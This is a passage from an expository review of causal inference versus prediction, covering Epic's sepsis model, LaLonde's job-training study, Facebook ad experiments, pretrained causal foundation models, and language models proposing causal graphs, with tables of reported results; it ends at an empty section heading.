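*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported that a patient with sepsis would have a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one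 in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

The move to a new hospital and a different definition of sepsis may each explain part of the drop. Another weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors often place those because they already suspect an infection. The chest tubes in the X-ray data caused the same problem. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that, before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the model's scores predicted it about as well as chance.

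In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, reducing its reliance on antibiotic orders and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training helps when the model moves to a new hospital. It wouldn't have fixed the problem with antibiotic orders, because they predict sepsis well and a learner that minimizes prediction error therefore gives them a large weight. Fixing that requires someone who knows that the order follows the doctor's suspicion of sepsis and that a warning after that point is of little use. This is domain input about causes, but one fact about timing is enough without a full causal graph.

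Flu Trends and the sepsis model are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often deployed predictors fail. Hoadley's credit scorecard, by contrast, still outperformed its simpler alternative three years later. Kandula and Shaman also argue that the reputation of Flu Trends is based too heavily on one anomalous season.

### Job training and LaLonde's test

Observational estimates of causal effects have a record of failure too. In the best-known test, the economist Robert LaLonde asked in 1986 whether the standard methods of the time could reproduce the result of an experiment. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes the study and repeats it with modern methods.

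The experiment was the National Supported Work program, which gave up to 12 months of job training to people with very poor prospects, such as former addicts and high school dropouts. Its organizers chose the trainees at random. Among the men LaLonde studied, training raised 1978 earnings by about $886.

LaLonde then set the experiment's control group aside and compared the trainees with men from two national surveys, as an analyst without an experiment would have to do. These men were older and more educated, and in 1975 they had earned about $14,000 on average in one survey and $19,000 in the other, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. LaLonde tried seven regression methods to adjust for such differences. The estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, as if training had lowered the trainees' earnings. Tests of how well each regression fitted the data were little help in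 identifying the estimates close to the truth.

In 1999 the economists Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They used the trainees whose 1974 earnings were also on record, for whom the experimental estimate was $1,794. For each person they estimated the *propensity score*, the probability of being in the training group given the recorded variables, and compared trainees only with survey members who had similar scores. Their estimates came close to $1,794.

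Imbens and Xu applied ten methods, several of which use machine learning, to the same data. With the first survey, the unadjusted difference in earnings was −$8,497, but the methods that adjusted for background all gave positive estimates, several close to the experimental benchmark of $1,794. To ensure *overlap*, they then removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group. This changed the benchmark to $1,911, and the estimates clustered around it.

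With the second survey, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 before trimming. After trimming, they were closer together, but all were negative, while the matching experimental estimate was $306. The samples were too small to rule out chance as the reason for the gap. Most of the modern estimates were also negative with LaLonde's original sample of men. The favorable result with the first survey therefore looks like an exception, although it comes from the version of the data that researchers use most often to test new methods.

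An analyst who had no experiment to compare with could have got a warning from a placebo test. Imbens and Xu estimated the "effect" of the training on earnings in 1975, before it began, when the true effect was zero. The experimental data gave an estimate near zero, but every method gave a large negative one with either survey, even after trimming. The trainees had been earning less than seemingly similar men for reasons that the remaining variables didn't capture. This result removes a reason to trust the main estimates, and for most of the samples trusting them would have been a mistake. It doesn't prove them wrong, because they also adjust for 1975 earnings.

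Estimates for individuals were worse than the averages. In the experiment, the estimated effect for different kinds of trainee ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the first survey and no trimming, the range was −$5,667 to $7,102, although the average was nearly right. An agency using these estimates to offer training to those who would gain most could have excluded many of them.

Better methods solved one of LaLonde's problems. Once the groups overlap, the choice of method matters much less, so analysts no longer have to guess the right formula. The remaining problem is ignorability, which no method can guarantee. Imbens and Xu show that it is sometimes plausible, using a study of how lottery winnings affect work. The study had six years of earlier earnings for each player, and its placebo tests came out well.

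### Advertising on Facebook

LaLonde's analysts had only a handful of variables, so richer data might have removed the bias. Facebook has some of the richest data on individuals anywhere, and its advertisers run larger experiments than any job program could. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 of these experiments in *Close Enough?*, compared with 15 in an earlier study. The median experiment included more than seven million people.

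In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group, who could see the ad, and a control group, who couldn't. Typically 77% of the test group saw it. To imitate an advertiser who hadn't run an experiment, Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who had seen the ad with those who hadn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own estimate of how likely each person was to respond.

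They used two methods. Matching compares people with similar propensity scores. *Double machine learning* trains one neural network to predict who will see the ad and another to predict who will buy, then combines them so that small errors in either have little effect on the estimate. The researchers measured the ad's effect as *lift*, the percentage by which the ad raised the rate of some action among people who saw it.

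| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

*Median lift.*

Both methods usually improved on an unadjusted comparison, but even the better one gave a result statistically different from the experiment's in about three-quarters of cases. An advertiser who thought a campaign had raised purchases by 24%, when it had raised them by 5%, would expect almost five times as many extra sales as the campaign produced.

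The bias remained because of how people come to see an ad. Each time someone opens Facebook, advertisers compete in an auction whose outcome depends on their bids and on continually updated predictions about that person. People who spend more time online set off more auctions, and they tend to buy more online whether or not they see the ad. The researchers had detailed data on each user from before the campaign, but the platform doesn't normally keep the information that decided each auction.

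A small example shows why a better learner doesn't help. A group of users have identical recorded features, but half of them are shopping this week. Shoppers buy the product 10% of the time and the others 2%, and the ad has no effect on either group. Shoppers are online more, so they make up 75% of those who see the ad and 25% of those who don't. The purchase rate is then 8% among those who saw the ad and 4% among those who didn't, an apparent lift of 100%. A perfect learner trained on a billion users would find the same 8% and 4%, because nothing in its inputs separates the shoppers from the rest.

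The effects are also tiny compared with the differences between people. For final steps such as purchases, the median campaign produced two extra actions for every 10,000 people who saw the ad, so a slight imbalance between the groups can outweigh the effect. Gordon and colleagues attribute the problem more to the data than to the models. They doubt that recording every auction would be worth the cost and conclude that advertisers will continue to need experiments.

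### Paying for experiments instead of assumptions

Facebook has automated its experiments and offers them to advertisers at no extra charge. When an advertiser's ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up ad instead and covers the small difference in price. The advertiser gives up the chance to reach the control group, typically 10% of the audience.

Sample size is a bigger obstacle for small firms. Suppose 0.4% of people would buy without the ad and 0.42% would buy with it, a lift of 5%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about 1.6 million people in each of two equal groups. Even in the study's large experiments, 40% of the results for final steps were not statistically different from zero.

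Past experiments can reduce the number of new ones needed. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023, revised April 2026) treats each experiment as one training case. The target is the campaign's measured effect, in extra actions per dollar. The inputs are facts that a platform records for every campaign, with or without an experiment, such as its budget, its industry and the share of the audience that bought the product. A random forest, a standard general-purpose learner, then predicts the effects of campaigns that had no control group.

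The most useful input was the count of people who bought within seven days of clicking the ad, a measure that causal analysts distrust. Some of these buyers would have bought anyway, so on average the count overstated the true effect by a third. But past experiments show how the bias varies by industry. The count was 1.2 times the true effect in online commerce, 1.5 times in retail and 2.0 times in travel. For a campaign with 1,000 such purchases, dividing by these ratios gives a rough estimate of 830 purchases caused by the ad in online commerce, 670 in retail and 500 in travel. The random forest learns finer corrections. An ordinary causal analysis should not adjust for clicks, because a click is a result of the ad, but here clicks are used only to predict the effect.

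Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 2,226 results from 998 experiments. Predictions for held-out campaigns explained 88% of the variation in measured effects, compared with 19% for the raw click-based count. If a manager calls a campaign a success when its effect per dollar passes some threshold, the verdict based on the predictions differed from the experiment's in 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for the click-based count. The 88% may be slightly too high because some inputs came from the same users as the measured effects and share their random variation. This should matter little with millions of users per experiment.

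This turns a causal question into one that a general-purpose learner can answer without a causal graph. It also allows the accuracy of the causal estimate to be scored on held-out data, which Hernán and colleagues said was not possible for causal questions. Amazon uses a version of the method to measure advertising on its own platform, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, independently developed a similar one.

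But the method needs many experiments. It explained 37% of the variation when trained on 50 results and 72% when trained on 400. It also assumes that new campaigns resemble the old ones, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 72% for advertisers absent from the training data. Gordon and colleagues also left out whole categories of campaign to test how far the method could extrapolate.

| Campaigns to predict | Trained on the same category | Trained only on other categories |
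|---|---|---|
| Aimed at new customers | 81% | 80% |
| Travel companies | 81% | 56% |
| Run in 2020, with 2019 as the other category | 81% | 60% |
| Small advertisers | 86% | 30% |

*Share of variation in measured effects that the predictions explained.*

Predictive performance fell by about 21 percentage points when only the year changed, so a platform has to keep running experiments to keep the predictions current. The researchers suggest running small tests continuously in the background, with extra ones where past experiments covered little. They warn that the click-based count may be a much poorer guide in search advertising, where people who click have often already decided to buy.

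The platform in effect replaces ignorability with the assumption that new campaigns resemble old ones. That assumption can also be wrong, but the platform can find out by running a few new experiments. This works well for a company that has thousands of campaigns and gets results within weeks, but a labor ministry is unlikely ever to have 50 comparable trials of job training, let alone 400.

The same difference in cost limits what experiments can show about the accuracy of observational methods. Researchers can check an observational estimate against an experiment only where someone could run one, which is where the estimate is least needed. Nobody knows whether the errors are larger or smaller for questions such as the effect of the minimum wage. Facebook may be an unusually hard case for observational methods, because its software is designed to show ads to people who are likely to act.

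### Causal advice from studies of association

Researchers also give causal advice without an experiment or a stated causal assumption, and Loftus cites surveys of how often this happens in health research. The largest of these to use human readers (Haber et al., 2022) covered 1,170 articles without randomized trials, published in 18 prominent journals between 2010 and 2019. Few articles stated an interest in estimating causal effects, but most used language that moderately or strongly implied them. About 60% of discussion sections recommended some action, roughly twice the rate in abstracts.

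An earlier survey looked at observational studies published in four leading medical journals in 2010. Of these studies, 56% recommended a medical practice, and only 14% of those also called for a randomized trial to confirm the result. News reports can add to the problem. Among the 50 health studies shared most on social media in 2015, reviewers judged the causal language too strong in 34% of the studies and 48% of the media articles about them.

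These surveys measure wording, and some of the recommendations may well have been right. Reviewers can also disagree about which words imply a cause. The surveys cover medicine, where systematic reviews and advance registration of trials are common, and Loftus suspects that fields without such checks do worse.

This evidence weakens one defense of general-purpose prediction, that the output of a model without causal assumptions contains no causal claims and so can't get them wrong. If readers act on the output as though it were causal, they rely on ignorability even if no one has mentioned it.

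## Experiments with pretrained causal models

Advertising platforms can train a learner to predict causal effects because they have hundreds of past experiments, but most organizations have few or none. *Causal foundation models* learn from simulated experiments instead. Developers train a neural network once, on a huge number of simulated datasets for which they know the true effects, and users then apply it to their own data without retraining. If this works, the effort of building one model can be spread over many causal problems, as it is with general-purpose learners.

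### Training on simulated interventions

The method grew out of *prior-data fitted networks*, which learn from synthetic tables how to predict one column of a table from the others. Stith and colleagues explain how developers adapt these networks to causal questions. Training repeats four steps:

1. **Sample a causal model.** The software draws a random graph and random equations from a *prior*, a probability distribution over causal models that the developers have designed. Suppose it draws a model in which half of all patients are severely ill (X = 1) and the rest are not (X = 0). Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the others. Symptoms are Y = 4X − T + noise, where T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest.
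2. **Generate observational data.** The software runs the equations to fill a table with patients. Symptoms average 2.2 among the treated and 0.8 among the untreated, so the drug looks harmful.
3. **Simulate interventions.** The software erases the rule by which doctors choose patients, then sets T to 1 for everyone and afterwards to 0 for everyone. Symptoms average 1 with the drug and 2 without it, so the true effect is −1.
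4. **Train the network.** The network receives the table from step 2 and the covariates of a further patient, but not the results of step 3. It outputs a probability distribution over possible answers, and training adjusts it to give the true answer a higher probability.

The software then starts again with a new causal model. When training ends, the developers freeze the network. An analyst can then supply a real table, mark the treatment and outcome columns, and get an estimate in a single pass. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, so it can take a whole dataset as input, as a chatbot takes a prompt.

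Step 3 is the reason for using simulations, because real tables don't contain the true effects that the network needs for training.

The score in step 4 is the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true answer, which penalizes overconfidence. The earlier table of recovery rates fitted a drug effect of +20 points if ignorability held and 0 if doctors had chosen healthier patients. Suppose the simulator produces such tables equally often in both ways. A network that gives each answer a probability of 50% has an average loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. One that gives +20 a probability of 90% loses 0.11 when that is right and 2.30 when it is wrong, an average of 1.20. The network minimizes its average loss by giving each answer a probability equal to how often it occurs among similar tables. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities when applied to the developers' prior.

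Pretraining, which is done once, can take little compute. In *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) trained a model called CausalFM in about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

### Three models and their priors

The first three openly available models all estimate the effect of a yes-or-no treatment, but their developers chose different priors.

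| Model | What it predicts | Causal models in the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | The range of outcomes a person might have under each treatment | Some have hidden common causes, so the effect may not be identifiable |
| CausalPFN | The average outcome under each treatment for people with the same covariates | All satisfy ignorability |
| CausalFM | The difference that treatment makes to a person's outcome | One network for ignorability and two for settings with a hidden common cause |

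CausalFM's other two networks rely on different assumptions. One requires an *instrument*, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing who gets treated, such as a lottery for places in a training program. The other requires an unconfounded intermediate variable through which the treatment has its entire effect on the outcome. Tar in the lungs might be such a variable for smoking and cancer.

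CausalPFN proves that the model's estimate converges to the true effect as the dataset grows if and only if the effect is identifiable under the prior. In the recovery example, a prior that contains both explanations gives an estimate of +10 points, halfway between the effects they imply, and adding more patients wouldn't change it. A prior restricted to ignorability gives +20.

Ma and colleagues use a similar theorem to criticize Do-PFN. They prove that a prior can't guarantee convergence to the right answer if it gives any weight to causal models that break the identifying assumptions, unless the resulting errors cancel. They therefore recommend that the analyst first decide from domain knowledge which assumptions hold, then choose a network whose prior contains only models that satisfy them.

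The theorem guarantees convergence to the truth only if the prior includes the true causal model, so it doesn't show that the narrower prior is safer. If doctors did choose healthier patients, the true effect would be 0, but a network with the ignorability prior would still converge to +20 with growing confidence. The broader prior's estimate of +10 would also be wrong, but its uncertainty could be wide enough to cover both 0 and +20. The better choice of prior depends on whether somebody can vouch for ignorability.

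### A comparison on simulated earnings

In September 2026, Stith and colleagues compared the three models with conventional methods on data based on LaLonde's study of job training. They used RealCause, the generator that Poinsot and colleagues had re-examined, to simulate earnings for trainees and for men from the two surveys. Because they simulated the earnings, they knew the true effect for every person. They averaged the errors over ten versions of each dataset.

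The strongest conventional method for estimating individual effects was the *T-learner*, which trains one model on treated people and another on untreated people, then takes the difference between their predictions. Software tuned both models automatically.

| Method | Individual effects, 16,177 people | Individual effects, 2,675 people | Average effect, 16,177 people | Average effect, 2,675 people | Median time |
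|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 8.97 | 14.00 | 17% | 24% | 18.4 s |
| T-learner | 9.04 | 13.65 | 28% | 4% | 1,803 s |
| Double machine learning | 9.96 | 15.45 | 34% | 29% | 1,808 s |
| Do-PFN | 11.96 | 20.20 | 88% | 89% | 115 s |
| CausalFM | 12.34 | 22.27 | 94% | 95% | 31 s |

*Errors. For individual effects, the root mean squared error in thousands of dollars; for the average effect, the error as a share of the true effect.*

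CausalPFN and the T-learner were about equally accurate on individual effects, with differences within the margin of error. This is impressive for a network that was not trained on earnings data. But an error of about $9,000 per person is nearly two-thirds of the average 1975 earnings of men in the larger survey, so neither method would reliably identify the people who would benefit most.

Do-PFN and CausalFM consistently estimated average effects too close to zero. For a true effect of $1,000, their estimates would typically be around $100 or less. In Ma and colleagues' own tests, CausalFM had the lowest error of the three models, both on ten synthetic datasets and on a different simulation based on LaLonde's data, though in that simulation it barely beat Do-PFN (0.478 against 0.482). Each comparison favored a model that at least one of the researchers had helped build. Cresswell, one of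 Stith's two coauthors, had helped build CausalPFN. Prospective users can't yet rely on any single ranking.

CausalPFN's hundredfold speed advantage also depends on how much tuning time the researchers allowed. They gave the tuning software 900 seconds per model, and the T-learner fits two models, so tuning accounts for almost all of its 1,803 seconds. A shorter time limit would have narrowed the gap, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

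A more basic limit is that the test doesn't show how CausalPFN would perform if ignorability failed. RealCause computes the simulated earnings from the recorded covariates, so ignorability holds by construction, and CausalPFN was tested on the kind of data its prior describes. In the real data, placebo tests cast doubt on ignorability.

### The domain input that remains

With a pretrained model, the analyst does not have to choose, tune or train an estimator. This work takes skill, but software had already automated much of it. The expert's causal assumptions cost more, and the user still has to supply them, so saving half an hour of computer time would barely change the $20,000 per analysis in the cost model.

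Some of the domain input is now in the prior. CausalPFN's developers trained it only on causal models that satisfy ignorability, so every user makes that assumption too and may not realize it. In *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) object that pretraining hides which assumptions a model relies on for a particular dataset.

The rest is in the user's table. Somebody must decide which column is the treatment, which is the outcome and which covariates to include. One possible mistake is to include a *post-treatment variable*, which is a variable that the treatment affects, such as birthweight in the smoking example. According to Stith and colleagues, Ham and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that pretrained models make when a user includes such variables, and proposed a way to filter them out.

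Users of CausalFM must also choose among its three networks. Software can't determine from the table whether a lottery affected earnings only through the training program, so users need to know how the lottery worked to make this choice.

A network can also give a range instead of a single number. Stith and colleagues describe one network that gives a range when an instrument is available but doesn't fully determine the effect. Another shows how the answer would change with hidden common causes of different strengths. To interpret the second network's results, an analyst still has to judge how strong a hidden cause could plausibly be.

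### Errors from a narrow prior

Even when the effect is identifiable, an unsuitable prior can bias estimates from limited data. Stith and colleagues report that Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) found such a bias in some pretrained models' estimates of average effects. They trace it informally to priors in which most causal models have little confounding, and offer a correction that removes it.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose treated people do better by 5 points, of which 4 are due to confounding and 1 to the treatment. From the covariates, the data give an estimate of the confounding that is right on average and has a standard error of s. The prior says that confounding is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ. The Bayesian estimate of the confounding is then, on average,

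4 × τ² / (τ² + s²).

If s = 1 and τ = 1, this is 2, so the network would remove only half of the confounding and estimate the treatment effect as 3. With a broader prior, τ = 3, it would remove 3.6 points and estimate the effect as 1.4. Four times as many people would halve s, and the network would then remove 3.2 points even with the narrow prior. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, unlike an error caused by a lack of identifiability.

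The models' uncertainty estimates may also be wrong. Stith and colleagues cite Mourao and colleagues (2026), who found signs that CausalPFN's intervals contain the true effect less often than they should, though it is unclear whether that study used the recommended calibration step. Other researchers have tried to correct for narrow priors by retraining a model for a particular task, which loses some of the convenience of a fixed network.

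Ma and Wolfinger point out that a very broad prior may lead to vague answers, while a narrow one may not cover the user's data. Stith and colleagues found no published research on the quality of priors for causal models, so developers have little to guide them.

Ma and Wolfinger propose using the data to choose among estimation strategies. Their system, MoE-Learner, represents each person in four ways: by covariates alone, or by the features a pretrained network for tables extracts when it predicts the treatment, the outcome from covariates, or the outcome from covariates and treatment. The system then uses the representation in which people who are close together have the most similar outcomes. MoE-Learner had the best average rank on three standard sets of benchmarks. Comparing outcomes this way can't detect a hidden common cause, so the system still relies on ignorability.

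### Adding partial graphs and experiments

The first three models can't use what an analyst knows about the causal structure. For example, they may give weight to causal models in which education affects age. Reuter and colleagues (2026) built a network, Graph4CFM, that accepts knowledge about which variables affect which others, directly or indirectly, and lets users leave any pair undecided. This knowledge changes how much attention the network pays to one variable when it processes another. Stith and colleagues describe the resulting gains as sizable but give no figures.

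*CIDER-FM* (Gao, Reuter and colleagues, 2026) uses experimental data instead. Its network accepts several tables from the same system, each labeled with the variables that an experimenter set. The experiments don't have to change the treatment of interest. For example, suppose an analyst choosing between models A and B wants the effect of X on Y but can only set Y. If setting Y to 2 shifts the average of X to 1.6, then Y causes X, and changing X would have no effect on Y. If the average doesn't shift, model A is right and X affects Y.

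Gao and colleagues prove that, when the prior is correct and the network computes the exact Bayesian answer, adding experimental data can't increase the average squared error. The error falls by the average squared change in the estimate. In the recovery example, the estimate of +10 is off by 10 points under either explanation, a squared error of 100. An experiment that showed which explanation was correct would move the estimate by 10 points, to +20 or 0, and reduce the squared error by 100, to zero. An experiment on an unrelated variable would leave the estimate and its error unchanged.

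Gao and colleagues compared CIDER-FM with a twin model trained for the same task on only observational data. Both received the same number of rows, so CIDER-FM got its experimental rows in place of observational ones. The test on real data used a light tunnel, like the one in Kühne and colleagues' study. The task was to predict a sensor reading after a change in the red light, and CIDER-FM's experimental data came from changing the green light.

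| Network | Simulated linear systems | Simulated complex systems | Light tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER-FM, with experiments | 139 | 289 | 6,810 |
| Twin, observational data only | 511 | 299 | 6,861 |
| Graph4CFM, with causal knowledge | 207 | 405 | 8,582 |
| TabPFN, prediction only | 425 | 772 | 9,042 |

*Mean squared error in predicting outcomes after an intervention.*

In linear systems, the experimental rows reduced the error by 73%. In systems with complicated equations and noise, they reduced it by 3%, and in the light tunnel by less than 1%, well within the margin of error. Gao and colleagues picked the linear and complex experiments at random, so many may have been uninformative. But they used a simulator to choose a promising experiment for the light tunnel, and it still made little difference.

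Causal knowledge made Graph4CFM less accurate in the light tunnel. Its error rose from 7,156 without such knowledge to 7,946 when the researchers specified that the red light affects the sensor, and to 8,582 when they added that the green and blue lights do too, though all three statements are true. Gao and colleagues caution that their tests don't match the conditions for which other teams' networks were designed, so this is weak evidence about the approach in general. But it shows that correct domain input can make a pretrained network's predictions worse. Graph4CFM learned from simulations how to use a causal graph, rather than following fixed rules as a conventional analyst would, and what it learned may not suit a new system.

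### Pretrained causal discovery

Other developers train the network in a similar way to supply the graph itself, using the simulated system's graph as the correct answer instead of a treatment effect. In *TabCausal*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on systems with many kinds of graph, equation and noise. It takes a table and outputs a probability for each possible arrow. With 20 variables, there are 380 possible arrows, two for each pair. If the table includes experimental rows, a second layer of input marks the values that an experimenter set.

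Markov equivalent graphs fit observational data equally well, so the network can only rank them by how common they were in its training. Li and colleagues therefore don't claim that it finds the unique true graph.

Researchers usually score a proposed graph by *F1*, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows that the method found. If the true graph has 20 arrows and a method proposes 20 and gets eight right, both shares are 40% and F1 is 0.40.

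| Data | Observational only | With some experimental rows |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated systems | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Real tables | 0.32 | 0.42 |

*TabCausal's average F1.*

These were the best scores among the methods compared, but the drop from simulated to real data is much larger than TabCausal's lead. GIES, a conventional search algorithm published in 2012, scored 0.29 on real observational data. In simulations, replacing 200 of 1,000 observational rows with experimental ones helped TabCausal considerably, as theory would suggest. The two scores for real data come from different sets of tables, one of 13 and one of seven, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of adding experimental data.

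### Unfamiliar systems and real tables

A pretrained network may score well in simulations partly because the test systems come from a generator like the one used in training, which lets it exploit patterns specific to that generator. NOTEARS, which had no pretraining, exploited a similar pattern when the variances in simulated data revealed the causal order. Public benchmarks make this problem worse over time because developers can add them to the training data of later networks.

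Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), who also developed TabCausal, built a broader test called *CausalArena* to address this. They assembled 1,200 simulated systems and initially released only half of them. A thousand have abstract variables, a hundred describe named processes, such as how wildfire smoke leads people to stay indoors and use air filters, and a hundred use scientific formulas, such as the correction of air pressure to sea level. They ran 18 methods, seven of them pretrained, on these systems and on 13 real tables with published graphs.

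| Method | Abstract systems | Named processes | Scientific formulas | Real tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

*Average F1 for three pretrained networks, observational data only.*

FoundCause led in all three kinds of simulation, but its score fell by two-thirds on real tables, putting it behind both of the others. GIES scored 0.48, 0.55 and 0.47 in the simulations, better than most of the pretrained networks. TabCausal scored 0.50 on abstract systems, well below the 0.81 reported in its own paper. Part of that difference is due to size, since the paper tested systems of up to 20 variables and CausalArena's have up to 100.

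Li and colleagues then looked for a simpler sign of overfitting to familiar systems. They listed the kinds of graph, equation and noise that each network's developers had documented using in training, and scored each network separately on the kinds not on its list. On these unlisted kinds, FoundCause's F1 was still about 60% higher than the average of four conventional algorithms, the same lead as on listed kinds. TabCausal's lead was 22%, about four percentage points smaller than on listed kinds. Two other networks, Arrow and AVICI, did worse than the conventional algorithms.

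FoundCause therefore generalized to unfamiliar kinds of simulation but not to real data. Real tables may differ from simulated ones in ways that these categories don't capture, such as hidden common causes or unusual measurement errors. Some of the published graphs may also be wrong, since they come from experts or from the reasoning behind an experiment, and nobody has verified that they are complete. Such errors would lower every method's score, but they don't easily explain why the ranking changed.

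More rows of the same kind of data helped only up to a point. On systems of 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. Arrow and another pretrained network, CauScale, got worse between 2,000 and 10,000 rows.

Once loaded, most of the pretrained networks produce a graph in less than half a second, while some conventional methods take a minute or more. But an expert would need much longer to correct CDFM's graph of a real system. At an F1 of about 0.4, if the graph and the system each have 20 arrows, the expert would have to remove 12 wrong arrows and add 12 missing ones, without knowing in advance which they are. Graphs of this quality are unlikely to reduce the cost of a causal analysis to the $3,000 assumed in one row of the cost model.

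## Experiments with language models as the source of causal assumptions

An expert who corrected a pretrained network's graph would use the column names, which the network never received. The discovery methods that Li and colleagues compared take in only numbers, so they process altitude and temperature like any other two columns. A language model can process the names, and its training text covers a large share of what people have written about causes and effects, so it might be able to supply the causal directions that used to require an expert.

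### Reading the variable names

*LMPriors* (2022) describes an early test on the cause-effect pairs that Mooij and colleagues had collected. The prompt described the two variables and gave a few examples of other pairs with their answers. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two causal directions. Without the measurements, the model identified the right direction for 83.5% of the pairs, compared with 58.7% for RECI, a statistical method that uses only the measurements.

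The researchers also combined the statistical method with the language model by adding the logarithms of their odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds. Suppose the statistical method gives odds of 3 to 2 that X causes Y, and the language model gives odds of 1 to 9. The combined odds are 1 to 6, which favor the same answer as the language model. The combination was right for 84.5% of pairs, about one percentage point more than the language model alone.

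Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) also reported high accuracy on these pairs. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) replied that such a score does not show that a model can do causal inference, or even that it has learned causal facts, because the model may only be repeating text it was trained on.

This objection matters to a customer if the model has memorized the benchmark's answers, because its score then doesn't show how well it will do on a new problem. It doesn't matter if the model has learned from geography books that air gets colder with altitude, since an expert asked the same question would also answer from memory. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point. Most scientific studies mix familiar variables with new ones, so a model that only recalled the familiar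 relations could still save a scientist some work.

### Memorized benchmarks

Srivastava and colleagues tested for the harmful kind of repetition on six networks that researchers often use to evaluate causal discovery. In one test, they gave a model such as GPT-4 a network's name and variables and asked it to list the arrows between them. The model reproduced the three smallest networks perfectly (an F1 of 1.00) and scored between 0.36 and 0.49 on the three larger ones.

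A perfect score on a small network doesn't prove that the model memorized it, because anyone who knows some medicine could draw an arrow from smoking to lung cancer. Another test, in which the model had to list a network's variables given only its name, gives stronger evidence of memorization. The model did this perfectly for three of the six networks, and it could hardly have worked out from the word "Alarm" which variables the Alarm network contains.

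Results for other models are mixed. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, recited a well-known network called Asia almost perfectly. It listed 15 arrows for another network, two of them correct, got none right for a third, and returned an empty list for Alarm. *DMCD* (2026), which introduces a method that combines descriptions of the variables with statistics, tested its language model for memorization by asking it to complete distinctive sentences from the benchmark papers and to identify the paper behind each dataset. The tests found no evidence that the model had memorized the graphs. A model that can't recite a graph may still have learned something from it, so these tests can detect memorization more easily than they can rule it out.

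### Graphs from recent research

Srivastava and colleagues also collected four graphs published too recently to be in the models' training data. Experts had drawn three of them, two of how COVID-19 affects the body and one of Alzheimer's disease. For the fourth, on bus delays in Sweden, experts had listed required and forbidden arrows. Given the variables of these graphs, the model could not reproduce any of the arrows from memory.

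They then compared three ways to find the arrows. The PC algorithm used only data, while the language model used only the variables' names and descriptions, building the graph outward from one variable at a time. The third method combined them. The PC algorithm normally deletes the link between two variables if it finds them independent given some set of other variables, but here it had to keep every link the language model had proposed, with the model's direction. It used the data to determine the rest.

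| Graph | Variables | Arrows | PC algorithm | Language model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 19 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Bus delays | 11 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 138 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

*F1, with nonlinear data.*

The language model scored 0.93 on Asia with the same procedure, so its results on familiar benchmarks were a poor guide to its results here. Combining the model with data improved the results on all four graphs, though every method failed on the largest. Where no original data were available, the researchers simulated them from the experts' graph. This probably overstates how well the combined method works, because real data would also reflect influences the experts left out.

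F1 can also exaggerate how much work a method saves. For COVID-19 in the lungs, the published figures imply that the language model proposed ten arrows, nine of them right, and that the combined method proposed 25, 16 of them right. An expert would need to make 12 changes to correct the language model's graph (one deletion and 11 additions) and 13 to correct the combined method's (nine deletions and four additions), even though the combined method has the higher F1.

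When the researchers asked about each pair of variables separately, the language model's F1 fell sharply, to 0.30 for COVID-19 in the lungs and 0.22 for Alzheimer's disease. One possible reason is that a question about only two variables gives the model no way to tell a direct effect from one that passes through a third.

Human knowledge still helped with the bus delays, where adding the experts' list of forbidden arrows raised the combined method's F1 from 0.67 to 0.70. When the researchers instead forbade randomly chosen arrows that the language model had not proposed, F1 fell on both graphs they tried. But experts are an imperfect standard too. The five who worked on the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the final version kept any arrow that at least two of them had drawn.

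Most of these results come from GPT-4-era models, which are now several generations old. Current models may well do better, but we can't tell from these scores by how much.

### Hiding the names

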